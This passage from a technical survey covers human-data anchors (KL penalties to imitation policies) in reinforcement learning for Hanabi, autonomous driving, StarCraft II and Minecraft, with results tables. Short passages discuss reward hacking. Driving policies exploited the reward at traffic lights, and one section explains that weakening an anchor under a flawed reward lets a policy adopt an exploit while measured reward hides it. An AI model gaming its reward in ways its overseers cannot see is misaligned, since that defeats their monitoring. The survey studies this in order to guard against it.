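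Each instruction produced the intended convention, and both agents scored about 23.8 to 23.9 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for an agent without an anchor. When several conventions earn the same reward, even a crude anchor can determine which one an agent learns, with almost no loss in score. Other-Play gives less control over the convention. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play tends to produce rank hints, and that getting a color convention required an extra reward for color hints, which gave inconsistent results.

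Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person hadn't seen the instruction | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person had seen the instruction | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The anchor gave the agent a convention that people could learn from a short text, and they benefited only if they read the text. An anchor trained on human games instead selects conventions that at least some partners already know.

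### Artificial partners in place of human data

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many partners instead of a model of people. The partners are self-play agents from separate runs and less skilled copies of them saved earlier in training. Strouse and colleagues (2021) found in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that this agent scored significantly higher with people in Overcooked than self-play agents or agents trained with a clone of human play, and that people preferred it. Varied partners can therefore provide much of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues got from human data, at least in a game this simple.

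The range of training partners has to include what people actually do. Self-play partners all pursue the highest reward, but a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to cook tomato soup and a Fictitious Co-Play agent that ignored this plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately generated partners with different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to score higher than an expert human partner.

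Off-belief learning, a method for Hanabi, avoids secret meanings more directly. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a player choosing at random had made them, so it learns only the literal content of a hint about the cards. Agents trained at later levels interpret moves as if an agent from the previous level had made them, which lets conventions develop from literal meanings. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, the first-level agent scored 20.5 points with its own copies and 20.4 with agents from other runs, while Other-Play's score fell from 24.0 to 17.4 when its partners came from other runs.

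### When human games are scarce

Most of these studies used different partners, so their scores are hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created a common test with "human proxies" as standard partners. To make the proxies, they trained clones on more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. In two-player games, the clones lost all their points in 11 to 18 percent of games, and the proxies in at most 0.1 percent. The proxies still predicted 63 percent of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones. Without the penalty, training from the same starting point produced weak or incompatible agents.

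The researchers released only 3,079 games, of which 1,858 have two players, so that others must work with little human data. These are average scores with the proxies:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other | All | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
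| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

In two-player games, a best response to a clone nearly matches the proxies when the clone is trained on all the data, but falls behind off-belief learning, which uses no human data, when the clone is trained only on the released games. The smaller dataset hurts anchored self-play more. The proxies, trained with the same basic method on about 54 times as many two-player games, score 10 points higher. A clone trained on so few games is a poor anchor because the penalty preserves its errors along with its human conventions.

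However, the anchored agent predicts human moves far better than one would expect from its score. In two-player games, its average negative log-likelihood on human moves is 0.96, compared with 1.33 for off-belief learning and 10.82 for the best response trained on the same games. The best response coordinates well with human-like players but chooses moves they would rarely make.

DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, scored 5.4 in two-player games, or 9.9 when given a description of the site's conventions. In three-player games it scored 14.6 with the description, slightly above every other method limited to the released data. Each score comes from only 100 games and is weak evidence about current models.

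The choice of test partner also affects the ranking. Hu and colleagues noted that agents trained without human games scored only about 16 points with a clone of BoardGameArena players, while piKL3 and the ordinary best response scored about 23. But piKL3 and the best response had both trained with models of the same players, and a clone's blunders can ruin a game for a partner that hasn't learned to expect them. The proxies blunder less than the clone and follow the conventions of a different site.

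The proxies may also differ from people in ways that matter, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave a direct test with human players to future work. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a design that would suit such a test. Each of 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The study used their answers to help develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Repeating the study with an off-belief learning agent and a human-anchored agent would show how the two approaches compare on scores and on people's opinions of their partners.

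## Self-play driving anchored to recorded human drivers

Unlike Hanabi players, drivers can't agree on conventions beforehand, and they have only seconds to predict what the strangers around them will do. However, self-driving car companies record large amounts of ordinary traffic, and researchers can use this human driving as an anchor.

Most studies of anchored driving use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 500,000 training scenes of nine seconds each. Each scene contains a map and the recorded paths of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In a simulator, one policy can control every car, as in self-play, or just one car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements (log replay).

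### Why imitation and self-play fall short on their own

Imitation is weakest in the most dangerous situations because recorded traffic contains few near-crashes, and so few examples of how to avoid one. Training also penalizes a collision like any other mismatch with the data. Small errors build up too. A car that drifts slightly from the human path reaches positions that the recordings don't cover, where the imitation policy predicts less accurately and the car drifts further.

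Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to imitate human drivers, and it predicted their recorded actions with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. When the policy controlled every car in 10,000 new scenes, 14 percent of the cars collided, 15 percent left the road, and fewer than half reached their destinations.

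Self-play gives a policy unlimited practice, but, as in Diplomacy, a simple reward doesn't determine which conventions it learns, such as which side of the road to use. Copies of one policy can also drive closer together than people would tolerate, because they all react the same way.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

An early combination came from Waymo, Google and Berkeley. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy called BC-SAC on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. It maximizes this sum:

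expected total reward + λ · (average of log π(a) over the recorded actions)

The reward covers only safety, and falls when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The second term favors policies that give a high probability to what the human drivers did. It applies only in recorded situations, so the safety reward has most of the influence elsewhere.

The researchers graded each scene's difficulty with a classifier trained to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in it. They compared BC-SAC with behavioral cloning, with reinforcement learning on the safety reward alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that trains in the simulator, which teaches it to recover from its own errors. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of scenes.

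| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest 1 percent of scenes, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL and 40 percent less often than the policy trained on reward alone. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, but the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs. Imitation therefore handles ordinary traffic well enough, and the reward helps mainly where examples are scarce.

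BC-SAC was also slow, covering only 88 percent of the distance the human drivers did. Its reward did not include progress, and adding a small progress term made it drive considerably further with little loss of safety.

Some of BC-SAC's failures came from the test itself. In a sample of 40 failures, 15 occurred because a replayed road user ran into a car that had left its recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Replayed road users can't react to the car, so a log-replay test can count even a sensible departure from what the human driver did as a failure.

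### HR-PPO: self-play with a small human anchor

Whereas Lu and colleagues relied mainly on human data and added a reward, Cornelisse and Vinitsky relied mainly on self-play and added a human anchor, an idea they took from work on Diplomacy. Their method, Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), uses a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving across 200 scenes. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removes it if it crashes or leaves the road. The training objective adds a forward KL penalty, KL(τ‖π), between the cloned policy τ and the trained policy π in the situations that π visits, with a weight of λ = 0.06.

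These are the results on 10,000 new scenes:

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed drivers | Left the road, with replayed drivers | Reached destination, with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

Cars trained by unanchored self-play collided three times as often when they drove among replayed human drivers instead of copies of themselves. HR-PPO collided with replayed drivers about half as often as the unanchored cars did, though it left the road slightly more often. The difference in collisions was largest on routes that crossed other vehicles' paths. In the training scenes, 40 to 65 percent of unanchored cars on these routes collided with replayed traffic, whereas HR-PPO's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points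 higher with replayed traffic than with copies of itself. Videos of 50 scenes suggested that HR-PPO collided less because it drove more like the recorded drivers and kept more distance from other cars.

The reward also corrected many of the anchor's errors. The researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions, and replaying these inferred actions took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time. Cars trained with HR-PPO left the road 2 to 4 percent of the time in their training scenes. But raising λ increased that rate, so a stronger anchor preserved more of the errors.

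### SPACeR: a stronger anchor that sees the whole scene

HR-PPO's clone learned from very little data and observed only one driver's view. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with CAT-K, which was trained on the full Waymo dataset and predicts each road user's next short movement from the positions of everyone in the scene. The policy being trained still observes only its own surroundings. It trained for a billion steps on 10,000 scenes, with a reverse KL penalty, KL(π‖τ), and an extra reward equal to log τ(a), where π is the policy, τ is CAT-K's predicted distribution and a is the action taken.

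Chang and colleagues measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that simulates each scene 32 times and scores how well the cars' speeds, distances from each other and positions on the road match what people did. Plain self-play scored 0.710, HR-PPO 0.716, SPACeR 0.741 and CAT-K, SPACeR's anchor, 0.766. SPACeR is less realistic than CAT-K, but its network is about a fiftieth of the size and simulates traffic almost ten times as fast. This speed is useful to companies that want to test their self-driving software in large amounts of realistic traffic.

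SPACeR worked nearly as well with a poor anchor. It reached 0.732 with a reference model that scored only 0.636, so self-play and the safety penalties can make up for many of an anchor's faults.

The KL penalty provided nearly all of the benefit. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on the task reward alone scored 0.70. Rewarding both goals and log τ(a) gave 0.69, and combining the goal reward with the KL penalty gave 0.73. The definition of KL explains the difference:

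KL(π‖τ) = −(average of log τ(a) under π) − (entropy of π)

Entropy measures how varied the policy's actions are. Suppose 60 percent of drivers at a junction go straight and 40 percent turn. Rewarding log τ(a) alone favors going straight every time, whereas the KL penalty is lowest when the policy reproduces the 60–40 split.

The realism score also has flaws. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while SPACeR's car continued along the road. SPACeR's car drove legally and stayed within the road edges, but received a low map score because it didn't match the recording.

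### Spiced self-play: how much human driving does an anchor need?

In June 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how the amount of human data affects the result. They call their method spiced self-play, because a little human data changes the whole policy. It has two stages:

1. **Fit the anchor.** The researchers took the path of one car per scene, a Waymo vehicle with an expert human at the wheel, and inferred how far it moved forward, moved sideways and turned in each tenth of a second. They trained separate clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of this data, then froze them.
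2. **Train by self-play.** A new policy starts from random behavior and controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. It receives +1 for coming within two meters of its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. PPO improves the policy, with an added penalty of 0.075 · KL(τ‖π), averaged over the situations the policy visits.

Training lasted 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. HR-PPO had trained for only 140 million steps because its simulator was far slower.

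The main test replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. Some collisions in log replay are unavoidable, so the researchers also counted at-fault collisions, in which the policy's car was moving toward a vehicle ahead of it. The score in the last column is the share of replayed scenes in which the policy's car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used for the anchor | At-fault collisions, replay | All collisions, replay | Left the road, replay | Score, replay |
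|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

With 30 minutes of human driving, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. More anchor data made no clear difference to at-fault collisions, although total collisions kept falling. A leading imitation model, SMART with CAT-K's fine-tuning, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent after training on the entire dataset of 52 days of driving. When SMART trained on only 30 minutes, its rate was 12.5 percent.

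With only ten minutes of recorded driving, at-fault collisions still fell, but total collisions rose and the score dropped below that of unanchored self-play. The clone was probably the problem. On new scenes, its average negative log-likelihood was 15.7, compared with 5.3 for the 30-minute clone and 1.6 for the 3-hour one, so it often gave very low probabilities to what people did. Penalizing the policy for deviating from such a clone pulls it toward the clone's confident mistakes.

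Even the 30-minute clone finished only 37 percent of log-replay scenes without a failure when driving by itself. Self-play evidently supplies most of the skill, and the anchor mainly influences how the policy uses that skill.

### What the anchor changed

The clearest change was in speed, with episodes averaging about 3.8 seconds without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. Training discounted rewards by 1 percent for every tenth of a second, so arriving in 3.8 seconds was worth about 30 percent more than arriving in 6.4. The people in the recordings had up to nine seconds, so the anchor only partly corrected the tendency to hurry.

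On average, unanchored cars were off by 13.3 meters along the human route and 2.4 meters to the side. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 meters. In videos, anchored cars also left larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at intersections.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. SMART reached 0.755 despite its higher collision rate, so a high realism score doesn't mean that a policy drives safely.

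The anchor raised the share of cars that left the road in log replay from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Some of this increase may come from the data, because 1.2 percent of the human trajectories counted as off-road when the researchers replayed them using the same coarse set of actions.

Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the anchored policy's crashes were less severe. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2 percent of the anchored policy's at-fault collisions, compared with 23 percent of the unanchored policy's. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For the unanchored policy, the shares of collisions with speed changes above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average change of at least 2.5 meters per second, but the paper reports an average of 2.1.

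The method also uses recorded traffic beyond the 30 minutes in the anchor. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 scenes. With only 10 scenes and the same anchor, the at-fault rate was 14 percent. Maps and starting positions are easier to collect than good demonstrations, and they can help a policy adapt to a new place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy to a new city through self-play on its maps, without recordings of human driving there.

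The advantage over imitation shrank in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the Waymo car's path crossed the most other paths, the at-fault rate was 4.9 percent without an anchor, 2.6 percent with the 30-minute anchor and 2.7 percent for SMART. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies beat both rivals by the same margins as before, but the rate with the anchor was only 0.1 percentage points lower than SMART's.

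### Replayed drivers do not react

No people took part in any of these tests, and a recorded driver can't respond to the policy by slowing down, giving way or becoming confused. A policy can therefore do well in log replay by learning to dodge traffic that never yields, which is a different skill from negotiating with a person. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed traffic instead of copies of themselves. These policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent with replayed drivers, the lowest of all, but 0.8 to 1.2 percent among copies. HR-PPO had shown a similar pattern, with a collision rate in log replay of 11.4 percent after training against replayed drivers and 14.7 percent after self-play.

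The tests therefore don't show whether people can anticipate an anchored car, whether they would take advantage of its caution, or what happens when two drivers adjust to each other at a merge. Unanchored self-play might do better with real drivers, since people in the Overcooked experiments worked around its odd habits and a clone could not. Real drivers might also misread a hesitant car and cause a crash that log replay would never produce.

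The policies were also tested among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. In the 200 difficult scenes, the at-fault rate with these cars was 3.8 percent without an anchor and 2.8 percent with the 30-minute anchor. That improvement was less than half as large as with replayed drivers, and the 3-hour anchor made almost no difference. Like replayed drivers, cars that only keep their distance are poor stand-ins for people, but the result is a reason not to assume that the gains in log replay will carry over to the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested a more direct test, in which people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality.

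### Naturalistic driving without human data

Self-play with a more detailed reward is a strong alternative to anchoring. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving in GIGAFLOW, without human data. They wrote human conventions into the reward, which covers staying centered in the lane, facing the right way, stopping for red lights and stop signs, and avoiding harsh acceleration, as well as reaching goals and avoiding collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in this reward.

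GIGAFLOW also gives each driver different random weights on the reward terms, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No driver can observe another's weights, and the policy has to cope with every kind of driver. As with Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked, varied partners make the policy less dependent on any one convention.

A single GIGAFLOW policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Rule-based programs controlled the other cars in all three benchmarks, although the paper describes some of these tests as driving among humans. As with the anchored policies, these tests don't show how GIGAFLOW would interact with people.

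A hand-written reward depends on designers noticing everything that matters. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on the map of a real city using a method similar to GIGAFLOW's, but fell short of its results. Their policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs.

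An anchor can supply some unwritten rules, but only if the clone's inputs include the information those rules depend on. In spiced self-play, neither the clone nor the policy receives the state of the traffic lights, so the anchor can't teach the policy to stop when a light turns red.

By July 2026, self-play without demonstrations had become stronger still. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) took only maps from recorded data and added construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and other hazards. Their policy came first on both the standard nuPlan benchmark and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive situations. The same training recipe was competitive in realism with the strongest anchored self-play method. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on SPACeR, now object that anchoring to human data keeps a policy close to recorded behavior when it could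 explore beyond it. They consider this most important in emergencies that the recordings barely cover.

These results show that a policy can perform very well in simulation without human demonstrations. The case for an anchor is that it saves design work. Spiced self-play needed only rewards for arriving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, whereas GIGAFLOW and TerraZero needed extensive rules and randomization.

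### Planners that start from imitation

Several planners start with a strong imitation model and improve it with anchored reinforcement learning. *AXE* (2026) freezes a 48-million-parameter network and trains a small add-on with PPO and a KL penalty of weight 0.02. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a language model that writes out its plan before giving a route, and applies a penalty of weight 0.04 to both the plan and the route. *Apollo World* (2026) uses a weight of 0.3, continues imitation training at the same time, and penalizes departures from recorded motion in the reward. Comparing the weights doesn't show which planner stays closest to human driving, because the rewards have different scales.

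*AXE* also limits the policy through the actions available to it. The policy selects from 8,192 paths derived from recorded driving, so it can't make a multi-point turn however large the reward. As in spiced self-play, the imitation training omitted the state of traffic lights, and the planner can run red lights.

Other designs control how the policy may depart from the imitation model. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the original model's planned path and learns corrections to it. *SimWAM* (2026) penalizes the distance between the new plan and the imitation model's plan, but weights differences along the direction of travel only a fifth as much as those in the other coordinates, so the policy can change its speed more freely than its path. In spiced self-play, unanchored cars differed from people most in their speed, so a planner with this kind of anchor relies on its reward to keep it from driving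 too fast, as those cars did.

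## Keeping human skills during reinforcement learning in StarCraft II and Minecraft

Some of the strongest video game agents are anchored to a human-imitation policy, even though their designers want the highest score and don't care whether the play looks human. Without the anchor, reinforcement learning may never find a reward, or may destroy useful skills before they lead to one.

### Sparse rewards

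A reward is sparse if an agent earns it only after a long series of correct actions. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them, a player gets a wooden log by hitting a tree for three seconds. The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) acts 20 times per second through a mouse and keyboard, so it must attack 60 times in a row to get a log. An agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. A log is only the first step toward a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

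In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time and try to destroy each other. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and it learns whether it has won only after thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues also explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Training therefore discourages the first steps toward what might be a better strategy.

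A policy trained to imitate human play helps with both problems. It sometimes chops down trees or builds aircraft when reinforcement learning begins, so there are already some successes to learn from.

### How early training erases later skills

Starting reinforcement learning from a clone is often not enough to preserve its skills. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. The agent first practices situations close to the start of a task, and each update changes a network that also controls its behavior in situations farther away. By the time the agent reaches those, it may no longer know what to do.

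One test of this used a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two of four tasks in a sequence. While the arm practiced the first two, its success rate on the last task fell to zero within 100,000 steps.

In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers started with a policy that imitated a rule-based program rather than human players. This policy scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the original policy raised the score above 10,000.

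That penalty covered only the situations the agent visited during training. Applying it instead to stored situations from the clone's original training data gave a somewhat lower overall score in NetHack, but better preserved the agent's ability to solve box-pushing puzzles deep in the dungeon, which it didn't reach early in training. For the robot arm, penalizing departures from the old policy in visited situations failed completely, because it pulled the arm toward that policy's behavior in the first two jobs, which the policy had never learned.

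A penalty on visited situations can still protect other skills indirectly, because it limits how much the network changes. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind (2019) combined imitation, a KL penalty and reinforcement learning in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent. AlphaStar's imitation policy first learned from 971,000 replays by the top 22 percent of players, then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

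For each replay, the researchers also recorded the player's build order (the first 20 units and buildings) and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The clone usually received this summary as an input, so it learned to play many different human strategies on request.

The agents then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Throughout this training, a KL penalty discouraged them from departing from the policy cloned from human play. The main agents also received summaries of randomly chosen human games and sometimes earned extra reward for following them, so an agent that had settled on ground units would still have to practice with aircraft.

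The agents trained in a league, where they played against current and past versions of one another. In ordinary self-play, agents can cycle through strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The league's main agents learned to beat the whole range of opponents, while "exploiter" agents looked for weaknesses. The program periodically reset exploiters to the clone so that they searched from human strategies. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

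To measure the value of the human data, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter training on one map, with both players using the same one of the game's three races:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with a KL penalty and human build orders | 1540 |

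On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, so without human data the agent stayed below the level of a very weak program. Reinforcement learning from the clone gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the KL penalty, which kept the agent near human play during training, gained another 380 points, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in this test.

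The test doesn't show whether the penalty helped by preventing forgetting, aiding exploration, or giving the agents more varied opponents. It also doesn't show how much the build orders help without the penalty, because the researchers added them last.

The full version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the official game server. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and placed above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The clone alone placed above 84 percent.

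AlphaStar kept some human habits that it did not need. It could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it seemed to make little use of this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human prior.

### Learning Minecraft from online video

StarCraft II replays record every command, but most Minecraft play is available only as video, which doesn't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring actions this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The model's keypress accuracy was 90.6 percent.

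The researchers used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a clone on the labeled video. The clone could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further imitation training on videos of people starting new games produced an "early-game" clone that made crafting tables 2.5 times as often.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items. Episodes lasted ten minutes.

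Many reinforcement-learning programs add an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by keeping the policy's actions varied. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this bonus is itself a kind of anchor. If U is a policy that chooses among K actions at random, then:

KL(π‖U) = log K − (entropy of π)

Raising the entropy moves the policy π closer to random behavior. Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL(τ‖π), where τ is a frozen copy of the clone from which reinforcement learning began. When several actions seem equally valuable, the agent tends to do what a person might do, such as continuing to hit a tree, instead of pressing keys at random.

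This forward KL suits an agent that has to preserve skills it can't use yet, because it penalizes the agent for abandoning things that people do.

### How far the Minecraft agents got

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward, with occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Early-game clone | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
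| General clone | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game clone | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The most successful agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 percent, compared with 57 and 15 percent for people with the same goal. But people made a diamond pickaxe far more often than the agent did, in 12 percent of episodes.

Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to collect logs and make planks. This agent also used a learning rate 15 percent of that used for the others, because at the normal rate it didn't even learn to collect logs. The penalty may therefore have helped partly by preventing large, damaging updates early in training. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference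 between making crafting tables and making diamond pickaxes is too large to dismiss easily.

The agent that began from the general clone never learned to smelt iron, probably because the clone almost never did so even when it had the materials. A penalty can preserve skills the clone already has but does little to create missing ones.

### Why let the anchor fade?

Baker and colleagues found that a large penalty kept the agent from pursuing the reward effectively, while a small one didn't prevent forgetting. They therefore started with a penalty weight of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each training iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. The penalty protects skills early on, when the agent can't yet earn rewards with them, and later becomes weak enough to let the agent improve on human play.

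Schmitt and colleagues had already measured the cost of a permanent anchor. They trained a large network on 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, with a penalty for departing from a smaller network that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning. These were the scores after 10 billion frames:

| Weight on the penalty | Final score |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
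| Falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |

The constant penalty helped at first: after 1 billion frames, the large network scored 40.0 with the penalty and 31.1 without it. But the penalty also kept the large network near the level of its teacher, the smaller network, which scored 39.7.

An anchor that fades completely can still help the agent find good behavior during training, but the final objective no longer favors human behavior. This is reasonable in Minecraft, where the game can check whether the agent has a diamond and the designers have no other reason to preserve human habits.

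Fading is riskier when the reward is flawed, because it removes the protection as the agent gets better at optimizing. In the earlier example, where the clone assigns an exploit a probability of one in a billion, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the optimal policy from almost never using the exploit to almost always using it. At the rate Baker and colleagues used, that halving would take about 1,400 iterations. The measured reward would rise during this change, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem. Language models trained on learned estimates of human preferences face this risk.

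Schmitt and colleagues also adjusted the weight on the penalty automatically, by training several agents in parallel and letting lower-scoring agents copy the settings of higher-scoring ones. This worked nearly as well as the best fixed schedule. If the reward were faulty, though, this procedure would tend to copy the settings of whichever agent had moved far enough from its anchor to exploit the fault.

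A human-imitation anchor can still be useful when the reward is reliable, if the training conditions are too narrow. A StarCraft II game has a clear result, but AlphaStar trained only against other programs, so Vinyals and colleagues used human data partly to prepare it for strategies that people were likely to use.

### Later agents

Reinforcement learning can also overcome a sparse reward without a human prior. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced a version of the Dreamer algorithm that learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to improve its policy. All of its Minecraft agents found diamonds within 100 million steps without human data. The failure of training from scratch in Baker and colleagues' experiment therefore applies to their algorithm and interface, not to reinforcement learning in general.

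Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practicing in the real game. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned a simulation of the game from recorded human play and practiced inside it, using rewards from a learned model. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent.

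Dreamer 4's anchor is a frozen behavior-cloned policy with a penalty weight of 0.3, and Hafner and colleagues describe no schedule for reducing it. They chose the reverse KL, KL(π‖τ), to keep the policy within reasonable behavior. Both choices suit an agent whose simulation and reward may be inaccurate for actions that people rarely take.

Other recent work preserves skills differently. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) continues behavioral cloning alongside reinforcement learning in Minecraft. For robots, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a small set of added parameters reduces forgetting. To train robots to navigate, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) freezes much of the network and drops the KL penalty. Removing the penalty improved performance, probably because the robot had to handle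 obstacle arrangements that were rare in its original training data.

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (October 2026) trained a clone on about 840,000 human replays of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, then improved it with PPO, using a KL penalty to anchor it to the original clone. With a penalty weight of 0.1, their smaller agent won none of 34 games against the Grandmaster version of an earlier program, Slippi-AI. A second run reduced the weight to 0.003 and changed several other settings. The resulting agent won all 24 of its same-character games against the Grandmaster version, and 240 of 244 games against the full set of opponents.

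The weaker anchor may not account for most of the improvement, because runs with weights of 0.01 and 0.03 also improved greatly after the other changes. The opponents in these games had built-in reaction delays and Faynt had none, but Faynt also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI without a delay.

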